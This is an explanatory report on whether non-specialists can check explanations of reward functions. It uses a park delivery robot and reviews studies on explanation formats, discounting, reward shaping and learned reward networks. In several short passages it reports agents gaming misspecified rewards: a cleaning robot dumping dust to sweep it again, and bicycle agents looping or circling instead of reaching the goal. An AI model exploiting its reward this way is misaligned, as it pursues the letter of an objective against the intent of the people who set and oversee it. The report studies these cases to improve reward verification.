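# Can people without reinforcement-learning training verify explanations of reward functions?

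## What a reward function is and what checking its explanation involves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a software agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this signal. The designer specifies how much each outcome counts, rather than what the agent should do at each moment, and training finds behaviour that scores well. A mistake in the reward function therefore leads to mistaken behaviour even when training goes perfectly.

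Somebody has to check the reward function before anyone relies on the agent, and that person often has no training in reinforcement learning. They seldom read the function's code. Instead, they approve or object based on an explanation of it, such as a table, a chart, a sentence or a video. People disagree about whether such approval verifies anything, partly because they mean different things by "checking".

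### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a park, which a designer has divided into squares. The usual mathematical model for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes decisions made step by step under uncertainty. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) lists the parts of an MDP as states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor.

A state describes the situation at one moment: which square the robot stands on, and whether it still has the parcel. An action is a choice open to it there, in this case a move of one square north, south, east or west. The transition function gives the probability of each state that could come next. On dry paving a move east nearly always ends one square to the east; on ice it might not. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there.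 The reward function attaches a number to each step:

| What happens on the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot delivers the parcel | +10 |
| The robot takes a step | −1 |
| The robot crosses a flower-bed square | −3 |

A step's reward is the sum of the entries that apply to it, so a step onto flowers gives −4 and the step that completes a delivery gives +9. Researchers test people on reward functions very similar to this one. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid, with +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface.

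A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a string of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 10 that arrives at t = 10 adds 10 to the return if γ = 1, but only about 3.5 if γ = 0.9. Because transitions involve chance, an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state.

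So the table describes single steps, but the robot's behaviour depends on totals over whole journeys. Knox and colleagues designed their van task so that people would easily recognise bad behaviour but struggle to work out the best behaviour from most squares. They think this combination is typical of many ordinary tasks.

Much of the research on explaining rewards assumes a linear reward function:

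R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features, which are measurable aspects of the state that a step leads to, and w is a list of weights that set how much each feature counts. The robot has three features (delivered, took a step, on flowers) with weights of 10, −1 and −3. On a flower-bed square φ = (0, 1, 1), so the reward is w · φ = −4. The return is then w · Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ), so two journeys with the same discounted feature totals have the same return, even if they look very different to somebody in the park.

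Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, use this linear form for a self-driving car that trades efficiency against distance from other cars. They point out that the form loses no generality, because a feature can be as complicated as the designer likes. That freedom can also make the function harder to explain. Three weights are easy to list, but if one of the features is called "comfort" and a neural network computes it, listing the weights leaves most of the function unexplained.

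### Forms of explanation

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, sort reward explanations into those that describe features and weights and those that show behaviour. Between their categories and some other work, the main forms are these:

- A full table lists every feature with its weight, like the one above.
- A feature subset keeps only some of the weights, usually the ones that matter most, and so might leave out the cost of a step.
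- Grouped features merge several measurements into a broader concept, such as "care for the garden" in place of separate entries for flowers, lawn and hedges.
- Demonstrations show behaviour that the reward favours, either as whole journeys or as a summary of what the agent does in the few states where a wrong action would cost most.
- A breakdown by component splits the reward that the agent predicts for an action into types, which Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, drew as bars for such things as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.
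- A counterfactual comparison sets two courses of action from the same starting point side by side with the reward for each, so that a viewer who sees +4 for a car driving straight and +2 for the same car swerving can guess what the function penalises.
- A plain-language summary puts the function, or some part of it, into words.

The evidence for these forms is uneven. The car example comes from *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024), which tested its method on a neural network standing in for a person. Plain-language explanations have been shown to human participants more recently, in a narrow form. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the feature it is uncertain about before people demonstrate the task, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) puts a similar sentence before questions about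 which behaviour people prefer. Both explanations identify a gap in a reward function the robot is still learning, rather than describing the whole function for someone to approve.

### Comprehension, fidelity and validation

Comprehension means being able to restate or use what an explanation contains. A fidelity check means judging whether the explanation accurately describes the reward function. Validation means judging whether the reward function will lead the agent to do what the person wants.

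*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) follows a software engineering standard that defines validation as checking whether a product "solves the right problems" and verification as checking whether it meets its stated requirements. To verify a reward function through an explanation, the explanation must be true of the function, and the function must suit its purpose. This report therefore uses "verification" more broadly, to cover both the fidelity check and validation.

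*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) gives an exact version of the validation test. A robot with reward function R′ is aligned with a human whose reward function is R if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R, written OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R). The numbers in a reward function therefore matter only through the behaviour they make optimal. Doubling all three of the delivery robot's weights leaves its best routes unchanged. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, and with no discounting the best policy is then to wander the park for ever and never deliver. Knox and colleagues make the same point about a small grid task.

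Suppose the park's head gardener reads this sentence: "The robot earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 for every step and loses 3 for crossing a flower bed." She understands it well enough to repeat it and to score any journey that someone describes to her.

Suppose also that a programmer typed −0.3 into the code where the sentence has −3. The gardener understands every word of the sentence, but she fails the fidelity check by accepting it as accurate. Nothing in the sentence could reveal the error, so to catch it she would need to compare the sentence with the code, the rewards for some actual steps, or the robot's behaviour.

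Or suppose that the sentence is true. The gardener wants the robot never to cross the flowers, thinks a reward of −3 will prevent this, and approves. But the robot will cross a flower square whenever that saves more than three steps (leaving discounting aside). This time she has failed at validation, although she again understood the sentence perfectly. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) recounts the standard example of this failure, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for the dust it collects off the floor. Its best policy is to dump the dust out and sweep it up again. The explanation "maximise dust collected" is completely accurate, and anybody can understand it.

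Other people could also do one check without being able to do another. An auditor could confirm that the code matches the sentence without knowing what the gardener wants, and a visitor who watches the robot flatten the tulips can reject the reward function without having seen the table.

Hurley and colleagues asked 55 adults to judge whether an agent that obeyed a set of rules would always win a simple game on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at which times. They are constraints on behaviour, not reward functions, but checking them takes the same kind of judgement. Some participants had to draw routes that obeyed the rules before they answered. When the rules guaranteed a win, correct answers tended to come with properly drawn routes, but when the rules were flawed, wrong answers more often did. People could draw routes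 that obeyed the rules and still miss that the rules also allowed losing routes. I would not rely on the size of that reversal, because the two answers required different drawings. Participants had to draw three winning routes to call the rules sound, but a losing route that still obeyed every rule to call them flawed, which is probably harder.

Checking whether people understand an explanation requires testing them, because their own ratings can mislead. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man under four reward functions. One gave a point for every dot eaten, and another took away half a point for every moment the character stayed alive. They then gave 100 people explanations of an agent's decisions and asked which goal the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People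 were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent's decisions in a similar situation, and 28.7% of the time with a written description of its next action. Yet they rated their own understanding almost identically, at 3.56 out of 5 for the video and 3.50 for the written description.

Other studies have people do several checks in one sitting. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had participants observe two simulated rescue agents and decide whether a text explanation was reasonable given the behaviour, whether it was helpful, and what the agent would do next according to it. Judging reasonableness is close to a fidelity check, but it compares the explanation with behaviour rather than with a reward function. Predicting the next move tests comprehension, and rating helpfulness gives an opinion. None of the three questions covers whether the agents were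 doing what the participant would have wanted, so a high score supports the explanation but does not contribute to validation.

### Who counts as a non-specialist, and why anyone asks them

A non-specialist is a person without training in reinforcement learning, whatever else they know. Researchers define the group differently. Anderson and colleagues excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of their 124 participants, 63 were studying engineering and 97 had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games like the one in the experiment. Mishra and colleagues tested their interface on ten computer science graduate students and three researchers in HIV and vaccines, none of them expert in reinforcement learning. All of these people meet the definition, but results from computer science graduates may not apply to people without a computing background, such as a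 head gardener.

Studies that recruit from the general public come closer to testing people without reinforcement-learning training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) recruited its 70 participants through Prolific, a website for hiring people for online studies. Knox and colleagues used a similar service, Amazon Mechanical Turk. They avoided the words "reward" and "return", explained the numbers as dollar gains and losses, and let people drive the van in practice rounds. Afterwards they removed the data of anyone who did badly on questions about the task, which left 50 people. That made sense for their purpose, which was to learn reward functions from human preferences, but it means the final sample excludes people who struggled to understand the task.

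Self-rating is the other common method, but people can overrate themselves. In *STL*, an earlier experiment from the same laboratory as Hurley's, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people how familiar they were with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Some participants thought that knowing everyday arithmetic counted as knowing formal logic. After reading participants' written explanations, the researchers lowered some ratings and raised none, to ensure that the people they counted as experts had the expertise.

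Specialists are often the sensible choice for the fidelity check, since a programmer can compare a sentence with the code far better than a gardener can. But they lack the crucial information for validation, such as how many minutes' delay a bed of tulips is worth. In the setting that Sanneman and Shah describe, a person and a machine work together towards some reward, and only the person knows what the true reward is.

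Even when a reward function is learned from people, people still need to check it. Wehner and colleagues note that methods for inferring a reward function from demonstrations or preferences do not consistently recover the right one, and they want users to be able to inspect the result for conflicts with their own values. Hurley and colleagues anticipate robots that owners can reprogram at home or on a farm, where the person who changes the instructions may be the only one around to check them.

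One of the three main views about how to proceed is that people should see the reward function itself, since that is what they are approving. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity it tested, although understanding fell as the number of features grew.

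On another view, people should see the behaviour that the reward produces. Huang and colleagues argue that users can anticipate what a robot will do if they understand its trade-offs qualitatively, even if they can't write down the equation.

Sceptics think a non-specialist's approval should not count as verification, whatever kind of explanation they get. They can cite Siu and colleagues, whose participants showed an affirmation bias, meaning they tended to judge specifications valid whether or not the specifications were.

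## Why a true explanation of a reward function can still mislead

Whichever of these views is right, someone has to use the rewards for single steps to predict what the agent will do. Besides an accurate explanation of the reward function, they need to know the layout of the park, the discount factor, roughly how the world responds to the robot's moves, and that the robot maximises an average. A mistake about any of these can lead them to expect the wrong behaviour.

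### Adding up a whole journey

Suppose the head gardener reads that the delivery robot "loses points for crossing flowers". This is true, at 3 points a square. Suppose also that the shortest route to an address takes four steps, one of them onto a flower-bed square, and that the shortest route around the flowers takes eight. Leaving discounting aside, the returns are:

- through the flowers: 10 − 4 − 3 = 3
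- around the flowers: 10 − 8 = 2

So the robot crosses the flowers. If the detour took six steps, its return would be 4 and the robot would go around. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the gardener needs a map as well as the table to predict what the robot will do.

She might ask for a bigger penalty. Any penalty above 4 is enough on this route. A penalty of 5, for example, lowers the return for crossing the flowers to 1, so the robot takes the detour. But on another delivery the detour might take twelve steps and return −2, and the robot would still cross the flowers with the same penalty.

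The discount factor also changes the threshold. In the first route, with the penalty at 5, the flower square on the second step and γ = 0.9, crossing the flowers returns about −0.65 and the detour about −0.91, so the robot crosses. The detour delays the 10 points for delivery by four steps, which lowers the return by about 2.5, and the four extra steps lower it by about another 2.3. Together, these losses are slightly larger than the flower penalty, which discounting reduces to 4.5. If the gardener tested her new penalty on paper without discounting, she could wrongly conclude that it would keep the robot out of the flowers.

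### The discount factor

Discounting can also decide whether an agent ever finishes its task. Imagine a patrol robot that earns 4 for going back to its shed, which ends the shift, and 1 each time it passes the park gate. The shed and the gate are each one step away, steps cost nothing, and a two-step loop brings the robot past the gate again and again. If it loops for ever, its return is

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

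At γ = 0.9, the return for circling the gate for ever is 5.26, more than the 4 for going straight to the shed, so the robot circles. At γ = 0.7, the return for circling is 1.96, so the robot goes straight to the shed. The switch happens at about γ = 0.87. Circling a few times before going to the shed is never the best plan, because its return always falls between the other two.

The reward table gives 4 for the shed and 1 for the gate at both discount factors. Someone who compares only those two numbers will expect the robot to go home. The standard definition of an MDP lists the discount factor separately from the reward function, so an explanation can describe the whole reward function without mentioning the discount factor.

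Designers do create loops like this by accident. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, gives a small example. A bicycle has to reach a goal a few squares to its right. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To help the agent learn faster, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move to the right now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each trip forward and back gives 1, and the bicycle can collect more reward by riding back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal.

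Klassen quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who had this problem in 1998 in a more complicated cycling task. They rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. "The agent earns points for riding towards the goal" would have been a true explanation of that reward function.

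### Different tables, same behaviour

To fix the bicycle's reward, the designer can take away for a move back whatever she gives for a move forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer picks a number Φ(s), called a potential, for every state, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step from s to s′:

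R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. The reason is that the extra terms cancel over a journey. Each state along the way adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, and the discounting lines up so that the two are equal. All that remains is

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

provided the potential is zero where the journey ends. The agent has no control over where it starts, so shaping raises or lowers the return of every possible journey by the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

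Now take a grid where each step costs 1 and there is no discounting, and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A step towards the goal raises the potential by 1, so its reward becomes −1 + 1 = 0. A step away lowers the potential by 1, so its reward becomes −2. From a square four steps from the goal, two possible journeys compare like this:

| Journey | Return when each step costs 1 | Return with 0 towards the goal, −2 away |
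|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in four steps | −4 | 0 |
| One step back, then five forward | −6 | −2 |

The direct route wins by 2 points under either table, but "Every step loses a point" makes the robot sound hurried, while "Steps towards the goal lose no points" makes it sound unhurried. Two gardeners who each received one of these true explanations could easily disagree about whether to approve the robot, although its best routes are the same under both tables.

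A change that looks gentler can be much worse. In the previous section's example, adding 2 to the reward for every step treats all steps alike, but it leaves the robot wandering the park forever. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* includes a proof that, without further assumptions about the task, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal behaviour, apart from transformations like multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

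With further assumptions, a designer can change the reward function in more ways without changing the agent's behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. For instance, if a move on ice succeeds exactly half the time, a designer can give a reward of 2 for success and 0 for a slip, or 1 for either outcome, and the agent will behave the same. These rewards are interchangeable only while the chance of slipping stays the same.

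If many tables lead to the same behaviour, perhaps people should see whichever is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022) tried this in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Their method searches over potentials for an equivalent version of a reward function that scores best on some measure of simplicity, then displays that version. Of their two main measures, one favours sparse rewards, where most of the numbers are at or near zero, and the other favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next.

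The method worked well on reward functions that had been deliberately complicated. In one ten-by-ten grid, the original reward was 1 at a goal square in the corner and 0 everywhere else. After shaping was added, in one case with random potentials, the method recovered something close to the original. It also recovered a reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

Learned reward functions were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some on computer-generated demonstrations and others on computer-generated comparisons between pairs of behaviours. In the grids, the simplified versions of the rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy, although the goal tended to stand out a little more. The rewards learned from demonstrations were further from the true reward, and shaping couldn't correct the difference. In a standard task about driving a car up a hill, the simplified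 rewards were much cleaner but still noisy. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in what the system learned. If so, the method is useful even when its output is noisy, because it removes complications that don't affect behaviour and leaves some that might.

Jenner and Gleave ran no user study, so the claim that these versions are easier to understand rests on their own reading of the plots. The measures of simplicity are also rough. The simplest version of the sparsity measure, the average size of a reward, is 1 for both tables above, because every step towards the goal has a matching step away. The smoothness measure favours "every step costs 1", because its reward never changes. Neither result shows which table a gardener would find clearer. Jenner and Gleave suggest using several measures and letting the user choose among the versions.

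They also point out that two reward functions can have the same optimal policies even though one is much harder to learn from. An agent trained on the original might therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version. The person approving the reward would then have seen a function that is equivalent in theory to the one the agent used but leads to different behavior in practice.

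### Beliefs about how the world responds

So far the reader has known how the park works. Suppose instead that the gardener remembers a gate that cuts the eight-step detour to six, but doesn't know that somebody has locked it. She calculates that going around returns 4 and crossing the flowers returns 3, so she expects the robot to go around and approves a penalty of 3. The explanation was true and her arithmetic was right, but the robot crosses the flowers because the detour still takes eight steps.

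Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) built a theory around this kind of mismatch in *Expectation Alignment*. They separate the world the person imagines from the world the robot acts in. The person has expectations about which states the robot should visit or avoid. She will accept a reward function if, in the world she imagines, every policy she thinks it could lead to meets those expectations. The reward function is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's actual world violates one of her expectations.

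Mechergui and Sreedharan's simplest example has two switches. One takes the agent to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the human supervisor has mixed them up. She accepts only reward functions that make the agent press the switch she believes is safe, which leads to the unsafe state. She rejects any that would get the agent to safety. They conclude that there may be no reward function that satisfies the person's expectations in both her own model of the world and the agent's.

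The example depends on rewards being attached to actions in states. The agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor has to reward pressing one switch or the other. If she could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would work equally well for her and the robot, however confused she was about the switches. That is a good reason to reward outcomes where possible. Rewarding outcomes wouldn't have helped with the locked gate, though, because delivering a parcel and crossing a flower bed are already outcomes, and the gardener was mistaken about which routes were available.

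The framework allows for other mistakes. People can be right about the world and still predict the wrong policy, or misjudge how likely a policy is to reach a state. They can also leave out things they think are impossible. For example, somebody who doesn't know that a robot can jump onto a table won't think to mention the table.

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested whether such beliefs change how people judge behaviour. Its 211 participants helped plan routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Most were undergraduates at one American university, and 70.7% had little or no familiarity with AI or reinforcement learning. The elf's goal was the same for everyone, but some participants, chosen at random, read that the ground was stable, while others read that it was extremely slippery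 and sloped towards the holes.

To measure the effect, the researchers computed the best routes on each map for both slippery and stable ground, with rewards of −1 for a step, +10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. On slippery ground, a step beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of sliding in, which added an expected loss of about 33 points and made even a long detour worthwhile. The same step on stable ground lost only 1 point, so a detour wasted points.

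Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback in three ways, by choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route into a better shape, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again. People who had read that the ground was stable rated a slip as less likely, and their feedback was closer to the routes that are best on stable ground. The study's estimates add up to a shift in feedback of roughly one standard deviation due to the instructions. Between a third and just over half of that shift came through changes in how people rated the danger. The researchers found no clear difference between the kinds of feedback, or between maps that looked grassy and maps that looked icy.

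The participants were not reviewing an explanation of a reward function, and their instructions were blunt, with one version beginning "BE CAREFUL!" Real misconceptions are usually subtler. Still, the experiment changed only people's beliefs about the ground, while their goal stayed the same, and this changed which behaviour they approved of. A person who checks a reward function by imagining what it will lead to relies on the same kind of belief.

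The participants never saw the elf walk, and watching it might have corrected their mistake. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching the agent would always work, because a cautious user may never let it take the action that would show she was wrong.

### Attitudes to risk

Expected return is an average over everything that might happen. Suppose the park has an icy slope that offers another route to the address behind the flowers. Half the time the robot keeps its grip, and the delivery takes two steps and returns 8. Otherwise it slides, and the delivery takes twelve steps and returns −2. The average is 3, which is what the robot gets for certain by crossing the flowers with a penalty of 3. An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either route, and if the delivery took eleven steps after a slide instead of twelve, it would choose the slope. Many people would rather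 have the reliable delivery, and they couldn't tell from the reward table that the robot has no such preference.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, looked at what people do when they have the whole model in front of them. They asked 15 members of their laboratory to plan for a short game with four levels (Low, Medium, High and Top). The player starts at Medium and makes five decisions, each time choosing one of three actions:

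- Staying put pays €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level.
- Climbing pays nothing and moves the player up one level with probability 1/3.
- Cashing in pays double the rate for staying put, but from Medium or above it drops the player one level with probability 1/5.

The participants knew every payment and every probability, and they had the background to understand them. They said what they would do at different levels and stages, with different amounts of money already in hand.

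Staying at Medium throughout earns a guaranteed €150. The policy with the highest expected return, found by working backwards through the game, mostly climbs and averages about €797, but it leaves the player with less than €150 about 30% of the time. Someone who cares only about the average can ignore the money they have already made, because it doesn't affect what they can still win. But 10 of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on how much they had already made.

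Lazzati and Metelli then measured how far each person's plan fell short of the best possible one, under different assumptions about what the person was trying to maximise. The average shortfall was 28% if people were maximising expected money, and 13% if they were maximising the expected square root of their winnings, which is a simple way to model dislike of risk.

These numbers come from 15 people and one game, and the researchers suspect that the square root fits this game too well. A plan can also fall short because planning is hard. The researchers measured each person's attitude to risk with a separate set of gambles. With those individual attitudes, the shortfall was 22%, worse than with the same square root for everyone. So attitudes to risk and mistakes in planning probably each explain some of the gap.

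These people could read a Markov decision process (MDP) and were given the full MDP, but most of them planned differently from an agent that maximises expected return. Anyone who checks a reward function by asking "what would I do with these rewards?" may well come up with a plan that the agent would not follow.

### Reward functions with no readable features

The gardener at least has a table with entries such as "delivered" and "on flowers". A neural network that learns a reward function from data may have no such entries, only a large set of numbers used to compute a reward from an image.

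In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined networks of this kind and said that, as far as they knew, they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. They had some reason to think a reward function would be easier to interpret than the agent's policy. A visitor being driven to the airport may be unable to predict the driver's turns, but the goal of getting to the airport is simple. Michaud and his colleagues expected policies to grow more complicated as agents became more capable, while the objectives people want agents to pursue stayed about as complicated as they are now.

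Their first task had a simple objective. An agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They trained a network to reproduce this reward from images of an expert agent's moves, each labeled with the correct reward. These labels are much cleaner than human feedback would be, and the network's output closely matched the true reward on moves from this task.

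The researchers then drew saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. To compute the true reward, the network would have had to find the goal in the image from before the move and check whether the agent covered it in the image from after. The maps suggested that the network's output depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in that image and 1 otherwise. In the training data, this rule nearly always gives the same output as the true reward, because the agent covers the block when it reaches it.

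They tested this guess with images that would never occur in the game. When they removed the goal block, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they put a block in both corners and let the agent reach one, the network gave a reward close to 0. With many blocks on the grid, it gave a negative reward.

The explanation "The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal" would have passed almost any check against ordinary play because it was true of the network's outputs there, but it misdescribed the rule that produced them. Michaud and colleagues describe a possible bad outcome in which the grid contains an object that deletes every goal block, and the network's reward leads the agent to that object instead of the goal.

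They found something similar in the video game Seaquest, where the network's output depended mostly on the score display. The score changes at the moment a player earns a point, so the network could predict the reward from those changing pixels alone. In Breakout, where the displayed score updates one step late, the position of the ball mattered most.

But a wrong rule doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. When the researchers moved the first network to a grid with goals in both corners, its outputs changed a great deal, but an agent trained on them did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. When they removed the score from Seaquest, the network's rewards became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still averaged 540 points, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. Saliency maps show what changes a network's output, but a large change in output may not affect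 the best policy, as with shaping, while a small one, such as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, can change it completely. So an accurate map can alarm people about something harmless or leave them unworried about something that matters.

Michaud and colleagues caution that their methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to, that they could give "a false sense of security", and that engineers should not trust them too much. The researchers could see that the saliency map for the grid was strange because they knew the true reward. People turn to learned reward functions when nobody can write the true one down, so a reviewer would have no correct rule to compare the map with.

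## The case for showing people the reward function itself

A list of features and weights fully specifies a linear reward function, whereas a video of the robot or a one-line summary always leaves something out. This is a reason to show the list to whoever has to approve the function, if the features are readable.

Suppose the head gardener reads the delivery robot's table and finds no row for dogs or picnickers. She then knows that the robot loses only the usual point for a step when it drives across a picnic blanket. She could watch it cross an empty park for a week without learning this. She can also use the table in another park, because the robot's weights will be the same even though its routes will differ.

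The table also gives her something specific to disagree with. She knows whether she wants the robot to cross her tulips whenever that saves more than three steps, even though she may not be able to work out its best route to every address.

A program can also generate the table directly from the code, so the programmer's mistaken −0.3 would appear in it. Somebody still has to check that program, but one check covers many reward functions, and the gardener only has to decide whether −0.3 is what she wants.

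Sanneman and Shah name three limits to this argument. A person may struggle to think about many features at once. The features may mean nothing to her, as often happens when a neural network computes them. And even if she understands every weight, she may not be able to turn the weights into a plan. So the most defensible version of the view is that people can use the reward function well when its features are few and meaningful.

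### Features or behaviour

Sanneman and Shah call explanations that describe features and weights "feature-space" explanations, and those that show behaviour "policy-space" explanations. Each of these two families has three members, which for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Family | Technique | What the gardener sees |
|---|---|---|
| Feature space | Direct reward function | Every feature with its weight |
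| Feature space | Feature subset | Only the weights for deliveries and flowers |
| Feature space | Abstraction (grouped features) | One weight for "care for the garden" |
| Policy space | Demonstration | The best route and the worst route |
| Policy space | Policy summary | The robot's choices where a wrong move would cost most |
| Policy space | Reward decomposition | The deliveries, steps and flowers that the robot expects to follow from a move |

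Both families of explanation, feature-space and policy-space, are meant to convey the weights and what they imply for behaviour. In 2021 Sanneman and Shah planned an experiment to compare all six techniques. They expected feature-space explanations to work better in simple settings and policy-space explanations in complicated ones, where there are many features, the features are hard to interpret, or the environment is large.

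### Measuring what people understood

To compare the techniques, Sanneman and Shah proposed four ways to test people's understanding. In the two tests about features, people either describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, or select and weight the robot's features from a list that also contains irrelevant ones. In the two tests about behaviour, they either choose the best of several courses of action or produce the best one themselves.

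Understanding a reward function's features and weights seems to be different from understanding the behaviour it produces. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's. She then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of scores that rise and fall together, and found two components. One was how similar the person's features and weights were to the agent's, and the other was how similar the resulting policies were. If people who understood the weights always understood the behaviour too, one component would probably have been enough.

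Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure of each kind. The measure for features is called feature ranking. Participants put features in order of importance, and the researchers break this order down into pairs, such as "A counts for more than B". If W_H is the person's set of pairs and W_GT is the true set, the score is

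FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

which is the number of pairs the two sets share, divided by the number of different pairs in the two sets together. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and somebody answers A, C, B. The true pairs are A > B, A > C and B > C, and the person's are A > C, A > B and C > B. They share two pairs, and there are four different pairs altogether, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The person got two comparisons out of three right but scores less than two thirds, because the wrong comparison adds two pairs to the bottom of the fraction.

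Feature ranking doesn't show how far apart the weights are. With weights of 10 for a delivery and 1 for a step, flower penalties of 3 and 5 produce the same ranking. But ignoring discounting, that difference determines whether the robot crosses the flowers on the gardener's first route.

The measure for behaviour is called best demonstration. The person gives the course of action that she thinks earns the most, and the researchers work out how much return it gives up compared with the best possible one. This loss is called regret. They divide it by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and subtract the result from 1:

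BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

Here ξ* is the best course of action, ξ_H is the person's, ξ⁻ is the worst, and R gives the return of each under the true reward function. If the best course of action returns 10, the worst −10 and the person's 4, she gives up 6 of a possible 20 points and scores 1 − 6/20 = 0.7.

The 2021 version of the formula divided by the best return alone, which gives misleading scores when returns are negative. In the earlier grid, where each step has a reward of −1, the direct route returned −4 and the route with one step back returned −6. The old formula gives the worse route a score of 1.5, although a perfect answer scores only 1.

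Even the corrected formula measures how much return the robot would lose by acting on a mistaken prediction, which may be very different from how much the mistake matters to the gardener. On her first route, crossing the flowers returned 3 and going around them returned 2. Suppose the worst route that the task allows returns −17. If she wrongly predicts that the robot will go around, she scores 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. By this measure she understands the reward function almost perfectly, even though she is wrong about whether the robot will cross the flowers, which is the one thing she cares about.

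### More features, more work

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compares a broad range of explanation techniques for reward functions with different numbers of features. Extra features lowered people's understanding and raised their mental workload, the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available.

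Grouped features supported understanding better than any other technique except direct information. Full or nearly full information came with a higher workload, while grouped features came with a lower workload and more favourable ratings when the reward function was complex. Grouping was therefore the best compromise for people who have to get through a long list of features.

The two most effective techniques both describe features. That counts against the 2021 prediction that showing behaviour would work better in complicated settings, at least when "complicated" means having many features. This result doesn't show what happens when people can't interpret the features at all.

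There is also reason to discount some of the success of direct information, because tests about features favour people who have just seen a list of weights. The list shows them which weights are larger, so they can copy the answer. Tests that ask for a plan are harder to pass by copying, and they are closer to the real task of someone who has to approve a robot.

Sanneman's thesis extends this work to people doing other tasks at the same time, and to teams of several agents. Across the experiments, she found the same trade-off between giving people complete information and adding to their workload. Grouping features was a promising way to balance the two, but the groups had to suit the domain, the context and the user. For example, the heading "care for the garden" might be useful to a park manager who has to approve forty robots, but useless to a gardener who values a single tulip above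 any amount of lawn.

People also rated scenarios more favorably when they had more agents. Sanneman suggests that simple, separate plans for many agents may be easier to interpret than complex plans for a few. If so, the total amount of information may matter less than how much of it a person has to combine at once.

### Letting a computer choose the groups

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers grouped the features by hand. Sanneman and colleagues wanted to automate this and to predict how useful and how tiring a given grouping would be. They used the information bottleneck, a method that compresses a description while keeping as much as possible of the information that helps predict some other quantity.

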